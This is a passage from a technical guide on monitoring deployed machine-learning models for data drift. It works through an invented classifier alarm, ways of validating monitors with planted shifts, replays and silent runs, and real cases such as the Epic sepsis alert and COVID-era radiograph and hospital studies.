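Retraining on corrupted inputs teaches the network a relation that no longer holds after the repair. In the earlier streaming service example, a network retrained during the failed join would learn that only 15% of users with zero recorded activity leave. After the repair, it would badly underestimate the risk for users who really are inactive. Retraining can go wrong in a similar way when the network's own warnings have changed the outcomes.

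A temporary change may end before the new network is ready. If unusual conditions last 20 days and outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the operator can't start training on data from those conditions until ten days after they end. It is better to have people handle the affected cases and to keep the data in case the conditions return.

Some training methods also use unlabelled new inputs to reduce the effect of an input shift, but these can backfire too. Cai and colleagues examined one that makes the embeddings of old and new satellite images hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss from the shift in the embeddings, but the loss from a changed relation between embeddings and labels grew. The network was no more accurate on the new images than one trained normally.

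### One alarm from signal to decision

On Tuesday morning, the invented classifier's monitor shows that 500 of Monday's 1,000 cases belonged to group B, compared with the usual 200 or so. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the analyst does not wait for a second test. The joins and table ages are normal, and the 100 stored inputs produce the same logits as at launch. By noon, the analyst finds that the inputs most typical of the new data come mainly from one business partner. The sales team confirms that this partner replaced another on Monday, under a one-year contract, and now supplies 600 cases a day.

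The input shift is therefore real and likely to last. The analyst raises the audits to 250 a day, as the monitoring plan allows, with half from each group. By Thursday evening, the network has been right on 334 of 375 audited cases in group A (89%) and 262 of 375 in group B (70%). Weighted by the groups' current shares, its accuracy is 79.5%, plus or minus about three points. This is well below the 88% minimum set by the two-point tolerance, and the network is making about 205 errors a day instead of 100.

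The growth of group B cannot explain the decline within group A. Among group A's audited cases, the network is right on 228 of 240 from the other sources (95%) but only 106 of 135 from the new partner (79%), a difference of more than four standard errors. The network does not receive the source as an input, so the apparent concept drift probably comes from something about the partner's customers that the inputs do not record.

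On Friday the service owner has to choose a response. Recalibrating all the predictions would also alter those for the other 400 cases a day, on which the network is still about 90% accurate. Retraining would be premature with only about 450 labelled cases from the partner. Human reviewers can check 200 cases a day, so the owner sends them the partner's cases on which the network is least confident. If the network is right on 55% of these and the reviewers are right on 95%, the reviews prevent 80 errors a day. Overall accuracy then rises to 87.5%, just below the 88% minimum, and the owner accepts this as a temporary measure.

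The first outcomes from the new conditions arrive 30 days after the change. About two weeks later, the team has 15,000 and retrains the network with the source as an additional input. The team trains on the old data plus 8,000 of the new cases, and uses another 2,000 to check that the new network is more accurate than the old one in both groups and for every source.

The remaining 5,000 become the monitor's new reference data. The team has to recalculate the embeddings, novelty scores and normal error rate, because the old values came from a different network. It also has to replace the expected share of group B, or the monitor will raise an alarm every day.

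## Checking the monitor with planted shifts, past data and live use

If a monitor raises no alarm for a year, the process may be stable or the monitor may be broken, and the log looks the same in both cases. Operators can check whether the monitor works by running it on data for which they already know the right response. Unchanged data show how often it raises false alarms, deliberately altered data show what it can detect and how fast, and past data show how it would have responded to a real event. Operators should repeat these checks whenever the network or the reference data change, because the scores and thresholds change too.

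### Runs on unchanged data

The operator runs the complete monitor on held-out data from normal conditions and counts the alarms, because the actual false-alarm rate can be much higher than the nominal rate. The data-depth charts described earlier had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% but signalled on 30–54% of unchanged images.

Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate precisely takes many runs. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* tested each monitor on 30 unchanged samples and got one or two alarms. Two alarms in 30 are compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 22%. Measuring a 5% rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 independent runs. With one batch a day, the operator of the hypothetical classifier would need 15 months.

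Drawing many batches from the same held-out cases is quicker, but the batch and the reference must not overlap. If the operator draws 1,000 cases at random, with replacement, from the 5,000 reference cases and compares them with the full set, the batch will resemble the reference more closely than new cases would. A KS test at the 5% level then raises an alarm only about 2.4% of the time, so the operator would underestimate how many false alarms to expect in use.

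Splitting the held-out cases into separate parts avoids this problem. However, random parts of one data set differ only by chance, so comparing them can reveal a wrong threshold but not a difference between the reference data and the live inputs. The radiograph researchers therefore also compared their reference images with unaltered images from a separate part of the collection. They got 7 alarms in 120 tests, close to the nominal 5%. They could easily have got more, since *Failing Loudly* found a detectable difference even between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits.

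Shuffling also removes weekday cycles, repeat customers and software releases, all of which can cause false alarms in a real stream. Running the monitor over several normal months of past data in time order keeps them. But an alarm in this run might reflect a real change that nobody noticed at the time, so someone has to investigate it.

To check that a monitor averages a year between false alarms, the operator has to simulate many years. For the CUSUM chart on audit labels, a program can generate audit results until the chart signals, and repeat this 1,000 times at the estimated error rate and at slightly higher ones.

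### Planted shifts

A planted shift is a change of known size that the operator adds to normal data. The operator can:

- draw more cases from one group
- distort the inputs, for example by blurring images or adding a constant to a sensor reading
- break the pipeline on a copy of the data, for example by blanking a field
- mark some of the network's correct answers as wrong, to imitate concept drift.

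The operator lowers the invented classifier's accuracy on group A from 95% to 89% by marking 6.3% of its correct answers in that group as wrong. A test that uses only inputs should then raise alarms no more often than before.

The stated size of a planted shift can be misleading. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues created a "10% increase" in male patients by drawing 90% of the new sample as usual and filling the rest with men. If half of the patients were originally men, this would raise their share by only five percentage points, to 55%.

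The same conversion makes one of their results more puzzling. Their combined test of image features and outputs detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients aged 65 or over. The test therefore detected the younger group's share of patients rising from 6% to about 11%, but the older group's share had to rise from 62% to 73%, a larger change. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that such tests may protect some groups of patients less well than others. An operator worried about a particular group should plant a shift in that group.

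Planting one shift in the data can cause others. For example, adding radiographs with pneumonia also adds radiographs with lung opacity. The operator should therefore record what else has changed.

A planted change can also test whether the monitor responds to the right thing. The radiograph study's most useful controls altered embeddings in ways that had a known effect on the outputs. One control, described earlier, left every output unchanged but still set off the embedding test. Another added a constant to all five outputs. In two additional networks, the output test detected the larger constants in all four trials, while the embedding test raised no alarm in any of the six trials, whatever the size of the constant. A third control moved the embeddings in a direction that the monitor had discarded when it reduced them to 64 numbers, and the embedding test missed this change in all six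 trials. Testing it only on blurred and rotated images, where it raised an alarm in 97% of cases, would not have revealed this gap.

To measure detection delay, the operator plants a change at a known point in a stream and counts the cases between the change and the alarm. Repeating the test with the change planted after a week, three months and a year would show whether a long normal period slows the monitor's response.

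Planted shifts cover only the changes that somebody thought of, and a monitor tuned on them may detect little else. One precaution is to keep one kind of shift out of the tuning and use it only for the final test. The radiograph researchers did this when predicting harm, fitting each prediction on nine families of image change and testing it on the tenth.

### Replays and silent runs

In a replay, the operator feeds archived data to the monitor in their original order. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study with retinal photographs, recommends replaying shifts that a deployed system has already encountered, before using the monitor live.

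A replay of past data must use only what the operator would have known at the time. If outcomes took 30 days to arrive, the monitor must receive them 30 days late. The operator should also choose the settings before the replay, because someone who knows the date of a change can easily find a window length that detects it.

Archives rarely contain many dated changes. A monitor that detects all of three past changes could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The dated changes are also a selective sample, because people remember the ones that caused visible trouble. A gradual decline that nobody noticed will not be among them, although a monitor would be most useful for detecting that kind of change.

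After the replay, the monitor can run silently on live data, with its alarms logged but not sent to the people who would act on them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest the same precaution for the models themselves when a hospital introduces them in a new setting. A silent run tests the monitor on the real pipeline, including its delays and faults. But two months without alarms are weak evidence that the monitor can detect a shift, because there may have been none to detect. A silent run also doesn't test how people respond to alarms. To test that, the team can plant a shift in a copy of the live stream and measure how long the analyst on duty takes to find the cause.

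### An invented record for the running example

The following record and the classifier are both invented. The team evaluated a daily KS test on the network's confidence, at the 5% level, and a CUSUM chart on the 50 daily audit labels, with the lower alarm threshold of 5.2. In each of 400 trials, it used a random half of the held-out cases from each group as the reference and built a day's batch of 1,000 from the rest. For the CUSUM chart, it simulated audit labels at the error rate each change would cause.

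| Planted change | Accuracy | Input alarms in 400 trials | Average days until the audit chart's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 21 | 372 |
| Group B grows to 25% | 88.8% | 86 | 66 |
| Group B grows to 50% | 82.5% | 400 | 4 |
| Group A grows to 95% | 93.8% | 388 | No alarm within a year |
| Correct answers change in group A | 85.2% | 18 | 8 |

Both false-alarm rates were close to their targets. The input test almost always detected the harmless growth of group A and, as expected, could not detect the change in correct answers. When group B grew to 25%, accuracy stayed within the two-point tolerance, but the chart still raised an alarm after about two months on average. The team accepted this because a chart that did not respond to such small losses would have been much slower to detect large ones.

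The team then ran both monitors silently for 60 days. The input test raised 14 alarms instead of the expected three, and nine of them fell on weekends. The team had allowed for the weekly cycle in its counts of group B but not in this test. The random trials could not reveal the mistake because they mixed weekdays and weekends. After the team changed the test to compare weekends with weekends and weekdays with weekdays, it raised four alarms in the next 60 days.

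Finally, the team replayed two weeks of data from the previous year, when a new web form had left one field blank. The input test raised no alarm until the ninth day, because the missing field barely affected the network's confidence. They added an hourly count of blank fields, which would have revealed the fault on the first morning.

### Chest radiographs during the pandemic

There is less evidence from real changes, and most of it comes from replays of past data. In the radiograph replay by Kore and colleagues, described earlier, the combined test responded late to the first wave of COVID-19, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

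The comparison's design probably explains part of the delay. Each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. Early in the wave, many images in the newer period still dated from before the wave began. Samples of 500 images had also proved too small in the planted trials. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing, so some results below 5% would have occurred by chance.

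The stable AUROC shows that the classifier still ranked images well on the 14 labelled findings, but not whether it handled COVID-19 sensibly, because COVID-19 was not one of them. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also affect automatic labelling and so hide a real loss of accuracy.

In this case, only the label-free test signaled a change in patients. It was more sensitive than measured performance, but the replay gave no evidence that the signal predicted harm.

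### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards between 2010 and August 2020. Each day, their network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They tested shift detectors by adding noise to the data and swapping variables, and chose an MMD test on the network's outputs.

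The replays included changes in laboratory testing. In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage. The shift detector did not flag this change, perhaps because it made little difference to the network's predictions. The detector did flag changes in how often doctors at another hospital ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After both changes, the network's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. The paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes, so the detection delay is unclear.

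The result also depended on the length of the comparison period. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. When they used 14-day windows that moved forward one day at a time, the test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown.

They also simulated retraining the network whenever the detector raised an alarm, and reported that this improved AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with never retraining. That figure is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the network without retraining would have scored at most 0.56, but elsewhere in the paper it scores 0.75 to 0.87 for five diagnostic groups. The researchers also seem to have chosen the retraining settings by comparing results on the same simulated period, which would exaggerate the benefit.

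The study did not compare the timing of alarms based on outputs with that of alarms based on measured accuracy. The output test could raise an alarm earlier because it did not require a two-week wait to find out which patients had died. But only the outcomes could show which shifts had done harm, and for which patients.

### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

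Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the sepsis model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The table shows daily figures for each week, with weeks counted from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
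| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

In the week beginning on day 7, the number of alerts was normal, but the share of patients with an alert was already higher than in any of the previous nine weeks. A monitor tracking this share in the pooled data, rather than only the number of alerts, could therefore have responded more than a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

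The higher share does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If daily alerts had stayed at 953, their level three weeks before the first case, the fall to 6,634 patients in the week beginning on day 21 would still have raised the share to 14%. The actual number of alerts was about 410 a day higher. Some of those extra alerts may have been correct, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

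Finlayson and colleagues write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, since a fever now often had a different cause. One of them chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, and the explanation is plausible, but their letter includes no accuracy figures to support it.

The hospital acted because nurses noticed the model's unusual output, not because of input novelty or measured accuracy. No one had yet established whether the alerts were wrong. Even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff, so a monitor for such a model should track the number of alerts per nurse as well as their accuracy.

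Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from 2026, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but it still produced a high number of alerts, many of them false. Because results varied so much between institutions, if a hospital used another's accuracy as its baseline, its monitor could raise false alarms from the first day or miss a real decline.

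### How models age

Accuracy can also decline too slowly for ward staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and gave seven more false warnings than in the original period. Spread over about nine years, those eight extra errors lower accuracy by less than one percentage point a year. Measured accuracy would eventually show such a decline, but only if compared with a fixed baseline.

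Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for ageing in four types of model, including a neural network, each paired with 32 data sets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it after a random interval, and divided its squared error by the error at the time of training. They reported that performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations.

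Some of the declines were sudden. On one data set, the neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. A test on the raw inputs would have given identical results for both models, so only measured error could reliably show the network's decline. The study did not run any input monitors for comparison.

The 91% figure has several weaknesses. It does not measure how large the declines were. The 128 combinations are far from independent, because the four models used the same data and many share prices rise and fall together. Of the 32 data sets, 15 came from airports and 11 from shares, so the figure is weak evidence about most other applications. Every task involved predicting a number, so classification was not tested. Share prices are also especially hard for some models. A random forest, for example, averages values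 from its training data, so it cannot predict a price higher than any in that data, and its errors must grow if the price keeps rising.

A trained model does not change by itself, so if its expected error rises, either the inputs or their relation to the correct output must have changed. Vela and colleagues nevertheless describe ageing as a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. They excluded data sets with abrupt changes in the predicted quantity, but this does not rule out gradual or less visible changes. A more cautious conclusion is that some models are very sensitive to changes that look minor on a graph.

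### Evidence from other fields

Almansour and Tonguz's experiment with aerial photographs also shows that the drop in accuracy depends on the model. When they moved from one collection of photographs to another, a ResNet-18 lost 13.8 percentage points of accuracy, while a transformer lost 7.4.

The best input test needed only 16 images, and checking predictions against correct labels would also have revealed the shift quickly. At the ResNet-18's original accuracy of 98.2%, two or more errors among 16 labelled images would occur only about 3% of the time, compared with about 74% at the new accuracy of 84.4%. But nobody labels a drone's images in flight, so in practice the input test would give the earlier signal. The researchers timed only the calculation, not the wait for a batch to fill, which depends on the application.

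In the music-streaming example from Leest and colleagues, the signal from labels came later than the label-free estimate but was more reliable. The label-free estimate missed the sharp drop in week 8.

Label-free signals were usually available first, but measured accuracy was better evidence of harm. None of these studies ran both kinds of alarm side by side on a live system with delayed labels and recorded which led to a correct decision sooner.

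### How rarely anyone evaluates monitors in use

The review by Naveed and colleagues, dated November 2026, suggests that such tests are rare in general. Of its 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are "grey" literature, such as company documentation and blog posts. The 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool break down as follows:

| Evaluation | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None of a formal kind | 45 | 58% |
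| Offline or under controlled conditions | 24 | 31% |
| In live production | 9 | 12% |

A source without a formal evaluation may still describe a good monitor, and companies may have tested their tools without publishing the results. But buyers cannot check unpublished results, and even a careful offline test leaves out late labels, changing pipelines and overworked analysts. The review also found no source that covered a whole production system. Most monitoring focuses on the prediction step, so a test of a monitor may not include faults that start elsewhere.

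Naveed and colleagues found the gap especially clear for generative AI, where most of the evidence comes from grey literature and vendors' own claims. Monitors for generative AI are also the hardest to check, because many of them use another language model as the judge.

An operator can still plant faults in a copy of such a system. Suppose a company's assistant retrieves documents and writes answers from them. The operator could remove the relevant document for 100 of 1,000 test questions, and for another 100 keep the document but insert a false statement into the finished answer. A useful monitor should flag most of each set and few of the 800 unaltered cases, and show which faults began with retrieval. A vendor who claims that a monitor detects unsupported answers should be able to report the share of cases it flags in each of the three groups, using the customer's own documents.
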